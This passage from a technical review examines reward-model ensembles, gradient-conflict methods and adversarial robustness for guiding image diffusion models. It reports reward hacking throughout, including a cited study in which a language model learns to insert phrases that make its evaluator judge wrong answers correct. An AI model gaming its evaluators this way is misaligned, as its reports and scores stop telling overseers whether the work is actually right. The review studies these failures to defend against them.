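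He and colleagues also tried a weighted sum that gave text accuracy 80 percent of the weight and the two checks 10 percent each. Text accuracy rose much more slowly with this sum than with GARDO, which is a reason to use extra reward models as checks rather than as targets. However, they reported only the optimized reward for this comparison.

### A similar rule for guidance

Guidance does not change the diffusion model's weights, but the denoising step without a guidance gradient is equivalent to the original model in fine-tuning. A rule like GARDO's could therefore steer with one reward model and reduce the guidance scale whenever that model ranks the current image much higher than the others do. This is an inference from the fine-tuning results, and He and colleagues did not test it in guidance.

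To rank a single image, the sampler needs others for comparison. It could first generate, say, 20 unguided images for the same prompt and record the scores of their clean-image estimates at every step. Estimates should be compared with others from the same step because reward models may respond differently to the blur of early estimates. Unguided images are safer references than a batch of guided ones because, if the same artifact spreads to every guided image, their rankings may no longer reveal it.

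Each check would need a forward pass but no gradient, so it would take less computation than a full ensemble member. However, reducing the guidance scale only stops the sampler from adding more of a pattern. Any pattern already in the image remains unless later denoising removes it, so the rule would have little effect if the disagreement appeared only in the last few steps.

### When the gradients point in opposite directions

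Two reward models can give an image the same score and still have opposing gradients. Methods from multi-objective optimization look at the gradients themselves. Two gradients conflict when their inner product is negative, so that a small step along one lowers the other's score. PCGrad removes the conflicting part of each gradient. As defined in *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026), it replaces $g_i$ with

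$$g_i' = g_i - \frac{\langle g_i, g_j\rangle}{\lVert g_j\rVert^2}\, g_j$$

and averages the results. This helps when one gradient is much longer than the other. With lengths 10 and 1 and a cosine similarity of −0.5, a step along the plain average lowers the second score, while a step along the PCGrad direction raises both. For two gradients already scaled to unit length, however, PCGrad gives the same direction as the plain average and only makes the step longer, by a factor of 1.5 in this case. It then acts as a larger guidance scale exactly where the models conflict.

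MGDA (the multiple gradient descent algorithm) instead takes the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients. If this vector isn't zero, a small enough step along it raises every score. CAGrad (conflict-averse gradient descent) also tries to improve the slowest-rising score, but its step has to stay close to the average gradient, within a distance set by a constant $c$. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) shows that $c = 0$ gives the plain average and that large values approach MGDA. In Kolli's experiments, CAGrad beat the mean on three of five tasks for the middle-ranked design, and MGDA beat it on two.

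In *Conflict-Aware Additive Guidance for Flow Models under Compositional Rewards*, Yu, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested PCGrad in guidance itself. They steered a flow model, a close relative of a diffusion model, to edit photographs of faces toward two descriptions at once, such as "sad" and "curly hair". CLIP scored how well the images matched both descriptions, so the conflict was between two goals rather than two reward models.

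| Guidance | Similarity to the original person | CLIP | BLIP text match | VQAScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the gradients | 0.543 | 0.290 | 0.525 | 0.751 |
| PCGrad | 0.602 | 0.276 | 0.444 | 0.578 |
| Yu and colleagues' method | 0.681 | 0.291 | 0.597 | 0.755 |

PCGrad preserved the person's identity better but matched the descriptions less well, including when measured with BLIP and VQAScore, which were not used for steering. Yu and colleagues' method measures the average cosine similarity between the gradients. When the similarity is low, the sampler relies more on a small network trained to predict the final reward from the noisy image. This method gave the best results in the table, but it can't directly replace averaging because it requires training for the rewards in question.

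The network also learns from the same rewards it is meant to correct. Yu and colleagues report that CLIP guidance can still produce adversarial artifacts, which make the network hard to train. An adversarial pattern can also raise one model's score while barely affecting the others. The gradients may then be nearly perpendicular rather than in conflict, in which case PCGrad changes almost nothing. For perpendicular gradients of equal length, MGDA also gives the plain average.

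### Errors that cause no disagreement

Disagreement reveals only errors that at least one model in the ensemble does not make. Suppose oversaturated colors raise every normalized score by the same amount $b$. The mean, median and minimum all rise by $b$, and so does $\mu - k\sigma$, because the standard deviation stays the same. Since the weights in each of these rules sum to 1, the gradient of $b$ reaches the image at full strength, as with a single reward model. A check like GARDO's would also miss the error, because the oversaturated image would move up in every model's ranking.

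## Which errors do the reward models in an ensemble share?

A shared blind spot is a defect that all or most members of an ensemble fail to penalize. Neither averaging the members' scores nor applying rules based on their disagreement can correct it. How well an ensemble protects against misleading gradients therefore depends on whether its members make mistakes for the same reasons.

### Four sources of common error

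One source of shared errors is a common backbone. PickScore and HPSv2 were fine-tuned from the same CLIP network and probably retain many of its image features. If CLIP represents a six-fingered hand almost exactly like a normal one, both reward models have to learn the difference from preference data.

Reward models with different backbones can still share errors that come from preference data. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban and colleagues fine-tuned the image generator FLUX.2-dev on PickScore and, in a separate run, on their own reward model. They built that model on Qwen3.6-27B, a large vision-language model, and trained it on about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where people compare the outputs of AI models. PickScore has a different backbone and was trained on different votes, but in both runs the images followed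 the prompt less faithfully than the original generator's, and the problem grew with training. Ban and colleagues suggest that a single preference score lets better appearance make up for missing content.

Low input resolution is a third source of shared error. Reward models that shrink images to 224 pixels all lose the same fine detail. A finger 15 pixels wide in a 1,024-pixel image, for example, ends up about 3 pixels wide. Small random crops keep more of this detail, but how much that helps in practice is an open question.

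The fourth source is how people give their judgments. A vote between two images records which one the rater preferred but not why. If both images have distorted hands, the vote contains no information about hands. If only one does, the rater may still choose it for its colors. Many preferred images therefore have distorted hands, and unless raters mark distortions separately, training does little to make a reward model penalize them.

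### Adversarial examples that transfer between networks

Networks can share weaknesses even when neither was built from the other. Research on image classifiers shows this through transfer, where an image optimized to fool one network also fools another.

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) used five classifiers (three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) and 100 ImageNet photographs that all five recognized. For each classifier, they altered the photographs until that classifier got all of them wrong. The other four classified only 5 to 39 percent of the altered photographs correctly. Having an architecture similar to the targeted classifier's made little difference. ResNet-50 got 17 percent right when the photographs were altered to fool VGG-16, and 18 or 21 percent when they were altered to fool one of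 the other ResNets.

The changes were large, typically about 23 brightness levels out of 255. Images with changes below 2 levels still fooled the classifier they targeted but did not transfer well to other classifiers. Guidance does not limit how much an image can change, so the results for large changes are more relevant to it.

Liu and colleagues also found that the gradients of different classifiers were nearly perpendicular, while their decision boundaries, where a classifier's answer changes, aligned well. A gradient describes a classifier's behavior only near a given image, but a larger change to the image can reach regions where several models are wrong together. Two reward models with perpendicular gradients at the start of a run may therefore share errors that guidance reaches later. Using those first gradients to estimate how correlated their errors are would make the ensemble look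 better than it is.

Making a classifier assign a particular wrong class to an image is harder than making it assign any wrong class. When Liu and colleagues optimized images against a single classifier to get a particular class, other classifiers almost never assigned that class. Other classifiers did assign the intended class to a large share of the images optimized against several classifiers at once. Some of these images also fooled Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose model and training data were unknown to the researchers.

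Guidance resembles the harder task, since it pushes every score in one direction. A pattern found with one reward model may therefore fail to raise a held-out reward. Using an ensemble makes the pattern more likely to transfer, and larger ensembles increase this chance further. *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) drew on 64 classifiers with different architectures and training data, tested the resulting images on seven others, and found that the success rate followed a scaling law in the number of classifiers. According to *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024), more varied ensembles also improve transfer, and attackers use random augmentation for the same purpose.

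Reward ensembles and random augmentations are also standard ways to make adversarial images fool more networks. Averaging the models' rewards reduces the gain from patterns that fool only one model, so the patterns that remain tend to fool many models, including some outside the ensemble. A higher score from a held-out reward model is therefore weaker evidence of a better picture when an ensemble guided the sampling. The comparison with adversarial attacks is limited, because an attacker's objective rewards only mistakes, whereas guidance can also raise every model's score by improving the picture.

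### Artifacts that most reward models miss

Hong and colleagues, in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether reward models score images lower for defects that people can plainly see. They assembled 202 pairs of images, with both images in a pair generated from the same prompt. According to human annotators, one image had structural artifacts, such as warped objects, and the other had none. A reward model got one point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

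| Reward model | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| LAION aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| GDino (object detector) | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM (prompt match) | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
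| UnifiedReward (quality and prompt match) | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

Random guessing on 202 pairs would typically score within about 0.035 of 0.50, so HPS and DeQA did no better than chance. The aesthetic score and MANIQA more often gave the flawed image the higher score. GDino and ORM scored both images the same in most pairs because they check whether the image contains what the prompt requests, and a deformed chair still counts as a chair. For a prompt about rubber-soled shoes and a wooden chair, GDino gave both images 0.4, ORM gave both 1.0, and HPS scored the flawed one slightly higher, at 0.336 to 0.329.

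Low resolution can't be the main reason for such mistakes. Many of the artifacts Hong and colleagues show, such as duplicated limbs or a human body with a bear's head, are large enough to see at 224 pixels.

They then used some of these rewards to fine-tune Janus-Pro, which generates images token by token, with reinforcement learning. This method sends no reward gradient back to the pixels. Training on HPS gave oversaturated colors, while training on GDino or ORM gave simple scenes centered on the requested objects. Combining HPS with GDino reduced these effects, but the images still looked oversaturated and unrealistic. Structural artifacts appeared in all four settings.

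Guidance would probably have the same problem, because an ensemble of rewards that don't penalize artifacts wouldn't systematically push the image away from them. How often artifacts appear would also depend on the diffusion model, so the Janus-Pro results don't show how common they would be under guidance.

As a remedy, Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward, in which the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B is asked whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. The score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Without retraining the model, they used a program to rewrite the question repeatedly, based on the model's mistakes on about 200 example images. The improved question mentions irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic effects. The accuracy of 0.80 may be somewhat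 inflated, since the tuning images were of the same kind as the test pairs.

Adding this reward to the training raised realism on the WISE benchmark in every setting:

| Rewards used in training | 1B model | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B model | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3550 | – | 0.5470 | – |
| HPS | 0.4515 | 0.5760 | 0.4745 | 0.6605 |
| GDino | 0.4100 | 0.5550 | 0.5170 | 0.6295 |
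| ORM | 0.4750 | 0.5600 | 0.5800 | 0.6355 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.4805 | 0.5765 | 0.5697 | 0.6470 |
| T2I-R1 (HPS, GDino, ORM and a question-answering model) | 0.4945 | 0.5580 | 0.5925 | 0.6450 |

HPS and ArtifactReward together produced more realistic images than T2I-R1's four rewards at both model sizes. When ArtifactReward was already included, adding other rewards barely improved realism but did help images match the prompt.

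However, adding ArtifactReward to HPS and GDino when training the 1B model lowered the WISE aesthetic score from 0.5960 to 0.5210, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated color. The WISE scores also come from GPT-4o, another vision-language model, rather than from people. On a second benchmark with different automatic judges, the same addition barely changed the perceptual quality score, which went from 0.4482 to 0.4494. The evidence that ArtifactReward reduces artifacts is fairly good, but the size of the benefit depends on the judge.

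### Five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds

The effect of a shared backbone is hard to measure with published reward models because they also differ in data and design. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, isolated it in a controlled experiment with language models. They pretrained T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes. The five copies at each size differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of training text. For each task, they then fine-tuned every copy five times as a reward model, again changing only the seed, which gave 25 reward models per size and task.

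On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, their accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more on texts selected for a high score. When one reward model picked the best of several answers, models from other pretraining runs rated its choice clearly lower than models from the same run did. When choosing the best of 16 answers, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time. Reinforcement learning reduced their agreement further.

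Eisenstein and colleagues then combined the reward models in ensembles of five. For Reddit summaries at the largest size, they used each ensemble's average score to pick the best of several candidates, and counted how often the chosen summary beat one from the original language model:

| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Five models with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
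| Five models with different pretraining seeds | 90% |

Giving the reward models different pretraining seeds more than doubled the gain from using an ensemble. Combining their scores with the minimum, the median or a penalty on spread generally did no better than taking the mean.

PickScore and HPSv2 resemble ensemble members that share a pretraining run, although training on different preference data adds some variety. ImageReward is more independent because it uses a BLIP backbone. The analogy is loose, since switching from CLIP to BLIP is a much bigger change than switching random seeds.

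Combining reward models with different pretraining in an ensemble did not eliminate reward hacking. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat assistant for helpfulness with reinforcement learning, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to roughly 50 percent for three of the five reward models and for the ensemble. In the preference data, the share was about 8 percent among both preferred and rejected answers. With the ensemble, Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. Training for factual accuracy made news summaries shorter and removed many of the numbers, leaving fewer details that could be wrong.

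The likely reason is that preference data constrains reward models only near the examples that people compared. Preferred summaries in the data were slightly longer than rejected ones, and all the members extended this trend to summaries much longer than any that people had judged. Similarly, if people slightly prefer vivid images, every member of an ensemble of image reward models may give its highest scores to colors far more garish than any in the training data.

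The amount of reward hacking detected also depended on the judge. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the ensemble members revealed less of it than PaLM 2, which was not trained on that data. A held-out reward model can therefore miss the same errors as the ensemble if it was trained on the same preferences. HPSv2.1, for example, is a poor check on images optimized for HPSv2.

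These results were less encouraging than those of Coste and colleagues, whose language-model experiments used synthetic preference labels instead of human ones.

Reward models from different developers vary more than copies with different seeds, but they can also share errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a language model on school mathematics by asking an evaluator whether each answer was correct and using the log-probability of "yes" as the reward. At first, the share of correct answers rose from about 30 to over 90 percent. After much longer training, it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", which made the evaluator more likely to answer "yes".

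They then averaged the rewards of four evaluators from different model families: the Qwen model being trained and fixed Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models. The reward became smoother, but the same late collapse occurred. Giving the evaluator the true answers for 1 percent of the training problems, information that none of the evaluators had on their own, largely prevented the collapse.

### Several rewards can delay hacking without ending it

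In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned an image generator on GenEval alone. The generator drew the requested objects but often left out the background, because GenEval checks only the objects and their arrangement. Adding HPS as a second reward gave richer scenes but, as reported above, only delayed reward hacking.

Some of that delay may reflect slower optimization. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, separate runs reached 0.976 on GenEval and 0.364 on HPSv2.1. A joint run that also included CLIP similarity reached only 0.924 and 0.313 in the same number of iterations. To show that the extra rewards themselves prevent hacking, one would have to compare runs at the same level of the main reward. Liang and colleagues made this kind of comparison for a KL penalty. Runs with and without the penalty showed similar hacking once their rewards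 were comparable, so the penalty had mostly delayed hacking.

In 2026, Ban and colleagues reported problems that remained with a much more carefully designed combination of rewards. They fine-tuned FLUX.2-dev with three rewards. The first was their preference model. The second was a faithfulness score, the share of about 18 questions per prompt for which the image showed the requested content. The third penalized unwanted additions, but only for prompts that called for strict adherence. In comparisons judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash, the fine-tuned generator had a win rate of 0.642 against the original.

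They then examined 205 of its failures and found two recurring types of reward hacking. Some images contained garbled text that the prompt had not requested, for example on a napkin. Others were photorealistic although the prompt had specified a different style, such as that of the children's illustrator Elsa Beskow. The faithfulness questions covered only what the prompt requested, so they did not penalize the unrequested text. They did check style, but this evidently wasn't enough to stop the drift toward photorealism.

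Ban and colleagues built a detector for each failure by giving a vision-language model a fixed question. The way they used the detectors made a large difference. When they added the detectors' verdicts to the reward, the win rate was only 0.526. When they used them as a veto, it was 0.635. With $z$ as the normalized preference score and $v = 1$ if a detector finds a failure ($v = 0$ otherwise), the veto replaces $z$ with

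$$z - v\,\max(z, 0).$$

An image loses any above-average preference score if it is flawed but gets no bonus for being clean, so the generator can't get reward just by passing the detectors' checks.

Even with the veto, the win rate was no higher than the 0.642 without detectors, so detecting a missed defect doesn't guarantee a better overall result. Clean text accounted for 9 percent of the generator's wins instead of 3, but the generator lost ground elsewhere. Averaging the weights of the two fine-tuned generators worked best, with a win rate of 0.660. In blind human comparisons on Arena, this version scored 69 points above the original.

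The two generators' errors also overlap. Out of 1,000 prompts, the version without detectors clearly lost to the original on 204 and the version with detectors on 234. If these losses were independent, both versions would have lost on about 48 of the same prompts, but they did so on 92. Some overlap is expected because some prompts are harder than others, and the two versions shared most of their rewards.

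Ban and colleagues saw no clear reward hacking of this kind when they applied the three rewards to another generator, Ideogram-4. However, fine-tuning could badly damage Ideogram-4's ability to render text, so they added a reward for correct lettering. The defects an ensemble has to catch therefore depend partly on the generator.

### A new defect or simply more models?

The argument for adding more reward models is that their independent errors cancel, even when nobody knows in advance which defects will appear. The five-member language-model ensembles support this, since they beat single models without a detector for any particular failure. But adding models works poorly when the defect barely changes each model's score.

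A simple model shows how poorly. Suppose that the score difference between a clean and a flawed image follows a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the same for every reward model. A single model then prefers the clean image with probability $\Phi(m/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. For $M$ models whose differences have pairwise correlation $\rho$, the error-variance formula gives the average score an accuracy of

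$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m/s}{\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/M}}\right).$$

HPS had an accuracy of 0.53, which corresponds to $m/s \approx 0.075$. If their errors were independent, averaging about 125 such models would match ArtifactReward's accuracy of 0.80. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, the average could not exceed about 0.55, however many models were added. Averaging one model like HPS with one like ArtifactReward would give 0.74, if their errors were independent and their scores were on the same scale.

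Adding an unsuitable reward model can also make the ensemble worse. Under the same assumptions, averaging ImageReward (0.68) with the aesthetic score (0.42) would reduce accuracy on these pairs to 0.57. The aesthetic score may still be worth including for other reasons, but not to prevent artifacts.

Ban and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX.2-dev with an existing recipe that used PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore throughout and added rewards for object placement and legible text in some stages. The fine-tuned model's win rate against the original was 0.290, compared with 0.461 when PickScore was the only reward. The recipes also differed in other ways, so the extra rewards may not explain the lower win rate, but using five rewards clearly wasn't enough to improve on the original. Enlarging one reward model's training data from 10,000 votes to more than 5 million raised the win rate from 0.537 to 0.642.

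Adding a reward model to an ensemble is useful if it detects a defect the others miss. Its overall accuracy at predicting human preferences is a poor measure of this. A better test is to collect image pairs that differ mainly in the suspected defect, keep those where the current ensemble prefers the flawed image, and count how often the new model prefers the clean one. HPS was wrong on 94 of the 202 pairs. If ArtifactReward's errors were independent of HPS's, it would be right on about 75 of those 94. Hong and colleagues report only each model's totals, so the actual overlap is unknown.

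In guidance, a new member must also provide a gradient that actually repairs defects. ArtifactReward's score is differentiable in principle, but following its gradient could produce adversarial patterns that make the vision-language model answer "no" without removing the defect. Using the detector as a veto avoids this risk because the detector only determines whether guidance keeps following the preference reward. The veto can stop guidance from making a defect worse, but the diffusion model has to repair the defect without a gradient from the detector.

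## How do the cheap defenses compare with adversarially trained models?

Random views and reward ensembles use published reward models unchanged. Adversarial training modifies the model so that small changes to an image no longer affect its output much. This takes more work, but it can stop the score from responding a little to every pixel, a weakness that averaging over noise does not reduce. Only one of the experiments below steers a diffusion model during sampling, and it uses a classifier instead of a reward model. The others optimize pixels directly, attack image-comparison models or fine-tune a generator.

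### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights $\theta$ to make its average loss $\ell$ on the training images small. Adversarial training minimizes the loss on the worst nearby version of each image:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} \ell(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $\delta$ is a change to the image, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest size allowed for that change. The exact maximum is too hard to compute for a deep network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD moves the image a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls it back if it has moved farther than $\varepsilon$ from the original, and repeats several times. Training then updates the weights so that the model gives the altered image the correct label.

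A linear score shows what this changes. Let $s(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$ separate two equally common classes, with $y = 1$ for one and $y = -1$ for the other, so that $y\,s(x)$ is positive when the answer is correct. An adversary who may change every input by up to $\varepsilon$ can lower this margin by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. Averaged over the training data, the worst-case margin is

$$\sum_i \big(w_i\mu_i - \varepsilon|w_i|\big), \qquad \mu_i = \mathbb{E}[y\,x_i],$$

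where $\mu_i$ is half the difference between the two classes' average values for input $i$. An input can therefore add at most $|w_i|(|\mu_i|-\varepsilon)$. If its averages differ by less than $2\varepsilon$, any weight on it makes the worst case worse.

Ordinary training has $\varepsilon = 0$, so the model can use thousands of faint correlations that each help a little. The weights on these correlations let small adversarial patterns change the output a lot, and adversarial training pushes those weights toward zero.

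One could train a reward model in the same way on pairs of images that people have compared. The adversary would change the images to lower the preferred one's score and raise the other's, and the model would learn to score the preferred image higher anyway. This makes sense only if the changes are too small to alter which image people prefer.

### Why robust gradients show recognizable objects

The gradient of an ordinary classifier usually looks like speckle, while that of a robust one often shows parts of the object, such as the outline of a bird. Researchers call this property perceptually aligned gradients. Following a robust classifier's gradient for a class tends to produce an image that resembles the class, which allows rudimentary image generation.

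Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain the property geometrically. Natural images make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels. The three researchers model them as a smooth surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. From any point on this surface, some directions lead along it to other natural images, and the rest lead off it.

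Let $P$ be the projection onto the directions along the surface, and let $f$ be one output of the model. A small Gaussian change $u$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ changes the output by about $\nabla f\cdot u$, and the average square of this is $\sigma^2\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$. If we keep only the part of $u$ that leads off the surface, the average square is $\sigma^2\lVert(I-P)\nabla f\rVert^2$. Dividing the second by the first gives

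$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]} \;\to\; \frac{\lVert(I-P)\nabla f\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2} \qquad \text{as } \sigma\to 0.$$

The left side measures how strongly the model reacts to off-surface noise compared with noise in all directions. The right side is the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the surface. So if a model barely reacts to off-surface noise, its gradient lies mostly along the surface, and vice versa.

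To see how much there is to gain, suppose the image has 150,528 inputs and the surface has 1,000 dimensions, a number chosen only for illustration. A gradient in a random direction would then have over 99 percent of its squared length off the surface.

Adversarial training discourages sensitivity in every direction because it doesn't use information about where the surface is. But the model still needs sensitivity along the surface to distinguish the training images, which lie on it, so training mainly reduces sensitivity off the surface. Srinivas and colleagues argue for this but don't prove it. In their experiments, off-surface robustness correlated well with how closely a model's gradients resembled those of a generative model.

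They narrow the explanation further by separating the signal in an image, such as the bird, from a distractor that carries no information about the class, such as the background. An ideal classifier's gradient lies entirely in the signal, because changing the background doesn't change its answer. They also distinguish weak, well-matched and excessive robustness, which affect gradients and accuracy differently, so training against larger changes doesn't always help.

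This division is less useful for a reward model because the background and lighting also matter when people judge a whole picture, so there may be hardly any distractor. More fundamentally, a gradient along the surface leads to other natural-looking images, but these may still be worse, as when a photograph becomes more saturated.

### A robust classifier inside a guided diffusion model

The best evidence from guidance comes from *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022). They used the original form of classifier guidance, in which the classifier takes the noisy image $x_t$ directly as input. An existing robust classifier trained on clean photographs would not have worked, so they trained a new one on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels.

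For each training image, their program added noise at a randomly chosen level and then applied up to seven steps of PGD. The total change was limited to a length of 0.5, which is less than one brightness level per input value if spread evenly. The attack stopped as soon as the classifier gave a wrong answer, because strong noise combined with a full attack could overwhelm the classifier at the start of training.

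The comparison classifier had the same architecture and had also learned from noisy images, but without the attack. Both guided the same diffusion model over 250 steps. Since the best guidance scale differed, Kawar and colleagues used 1 for the robust classifier and 0.5 for the ordinary one. They generated 50,000 images under each condition:

| Measure | No guidance | Ordinary classifier | Robust classifier |
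|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 5.91 | 2.97 | 2.85 |
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

FID compares the features that the classifier Inception V3 extracts from generated and real images. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones.

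The ordinary classifier already gave 96 percent of the improvement in FID. The robust classifier had lower recall because it used a larger guidance scale, and stronger guidance reduces variety with either classifier. When both used a scale of 1, the robust classifier had higher precision (0.82 against 0.80) and recall (0.56 against 0.53). In a smaller test on CIFAR-10, it also had better FID at every nonzero scale, but its best value was only slightly better than the ordinary classifier's (7.58 against 7.62).

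Kawar and colleagues cite an earlier suggestion that classifier guidance may partly act as an adversarial attack on Inception, which would improve FID without improving the pictures. They therefore also had people compare 200 pairs of images, each pair made from the same class and random seed, and choose the one that was more realistic and closer to the description. Raters chose the robust classifier's image in 40.4 percent of the 5,018 answers, the ordinary classifier's in 32.4 percent, and "same" in the rest.

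Among raters who picked a side, a majority preferred the robust classifier's image in 61.5 percent of pairs and the ordinary classifier's in 31.5 percent. More than 70 percent of them preferred the robust classifier's image in 35.0 percent of pairs and the ordinary classifier's in 13.5 percent. Overall, raters moderately preferred the robust classifier's images, but they often saw no difference.

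In the few examples where the ordinary classifier did better, its pictures mostly had better lighting, saturation or focus. Robust training wouldn't necessarily improve these, since they are visible properties of the whole image.

It's hard to predict from this how much a robust reward model would help. Training on noisy images already makes gradients easier to interpret, which gave the ordinary classifier an advantage over PickScore and ImageReward, which were trained on finished pictures. A robust version of those models might therefore bring a larger gain. But this diffusion model already received the class as an input, so guidance only had to strengthen its effect. Guiding an image to match a text prompt with several objects and relations is a harder task for the reward model.

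One of the paper's theoretical arguments also proves less than it claims. Kawar and colleagues point out that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every class output leaves the classifier's loss unchanged, although it changes the gradient of each output. They conclude that ordinary training does not control gradients and that adversarial training does. However, guidance follows the gradient of $\log p(y\mid x)$, and $g$ cancels there too:

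$$h_y + g - \log\sum_j e^{h_j+g} = h_y - \log\sum_j e^{h_j}.$$

It also cancels in the attack, because the attack uses the same loss. The geometric explanation and the measured results are better reasons to expect useful gradients from a robust model.

### Robust CLIP against augmented views

Kawar and colleagues proposed extending their method to CLIP to guide text-to-image models. Two of them, Ganz and Elad, later used a robust CLIP in CLIPAG, which generates images without a generator by optimizing the pixels over augmented views. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, still list guiding generative models as something to explore.

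They made CLIP robust by fine-tuning its image encoder for two epochs on ImageNet, against changes of up to 4 brightness levels out of 255 in every input. They compared two existing training methods. TeCoA trains the encoder to classify altered images correctly, so it needs labels. FARE needs none. It keeps the vector $\phi(x+\delta)$ for an altered image close to the vector that the original encoder gave the unaltered one:

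$$\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\lVert\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\big\rVert^2\Big].$$

Since FARE roughly preserves the original vectors, the robust encoder still works with CLIP's text encoder.

The appendix contains the closest comparison between robust training and random views. Croce and colleagues started from a nearly uniform gray image and changed its pixels to raise its CLIP similarity to a text. This mainly produced noise with the ordinary model and no random views, while the robust models produced recognizable features of the subject.

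When the test was repeated for 1,000 rounds, with 32 random views per round made by color changes, shifts and cutout, even the ordinary model gave interpretable images. The robust models still gave better ones, with much less high-frequency noise.

The views removed a large part of the problem, and robust training removed more of it. The two also worked well together. But this judgment is based on looking at a few examples, and the runs with and without views used different optimizers and numbers of rounds. Croce and colleagues also don't say whether a robust model without views beats an ordinary model with them, which someone choosing between the two defenses would want to know.

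The test differs from guidance in two ways. It scored 32,000 views per image, compared with 800 in a guided run of 50 steps with 16 views per step, so the optimizer had far more opportunity to find patterns that survive the views. It also had no diffusion model to remove noise or keep the picture realistic. I expect both differences to make the ordinary model look worse than it would in guidance.

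A related experiment gives numbers for robust training alone. Instead of a text, the target was the vector of a photograph, and the program again changed the pixels of a gray image until its vector matched. Croce and colleagues did this for 100 photographs and had other models compare the results with the originals. One of these was DINO, an image encoder trained without text:

| Model that supplied the gradient | Similarity according to ordinary CLIP | Similarity according to ordinary DINO |
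|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| Robust CLIP (FARE) | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Robust CLIP (TeCoA) | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Ordinary DINO | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Robust DINO (FARE) | 0.52 | 0.82 |

Reconstructions guided by ordinary CLIP scored almost perfectly on CLIP similarity but had almost no similarity according to DINO. When a robust CLIP supplied the gradient, the CLIP and DINO scores were much closer. This is consistent with robust training replacing adversarial patterns with real content.

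The pattern in the first row fooled CLIP and hardly affected DINO, but nobody had optimized it against DINO, so the result doesn't show that an ensemble of the two would solve the problem. Croce and colleagues also tested DreamSim, which joins the features of two CLIP models and DINO to judge which of two images people would find more similar to a third. It was right 96.2 percent of the time on ordinary images and 0.5 percent after an attack on the whole ensemble with changes of up to 4 brightness levels. Its three members, attacked one at a time, scored between 0.1 and 3.6 percent. A single robust CLIP encoder kept an accuracy of 74 to 87 percent, depending on its training.

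DreamSim joins its networks' features instead of averaging their gradients, and an attack is designed only to cause mistakes, so the 0.5 percent figure is weak evidence of how often guided images go wrong. It does show that combining different networks does not necessarily remove the small changes that fool all of them.

### Flattening the reward without retraining it

Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning (RSA-FT), the method of Kim and Sim, takes a middle course. It borrows the worst case from adversarial training but leaves the reward model's weights alone. For each generated image $x$, it does the following:

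1. It computes the reward gradient $g = \nabla r(x)$.
2. It moves the image a short distance $\varepsilon$ against this gradient, to $x - \varepsilon\, g/\lVert g\rVert$, where the reward is slightly lower.
3. It computes the gradient again at this slightly worse image and uses it to update the diffusion model.

For a small $\varepsilon$, the second gradient is approximately

$$g - \varepsilon H\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert} = \nabla\big(r(x)-\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert\big),$$

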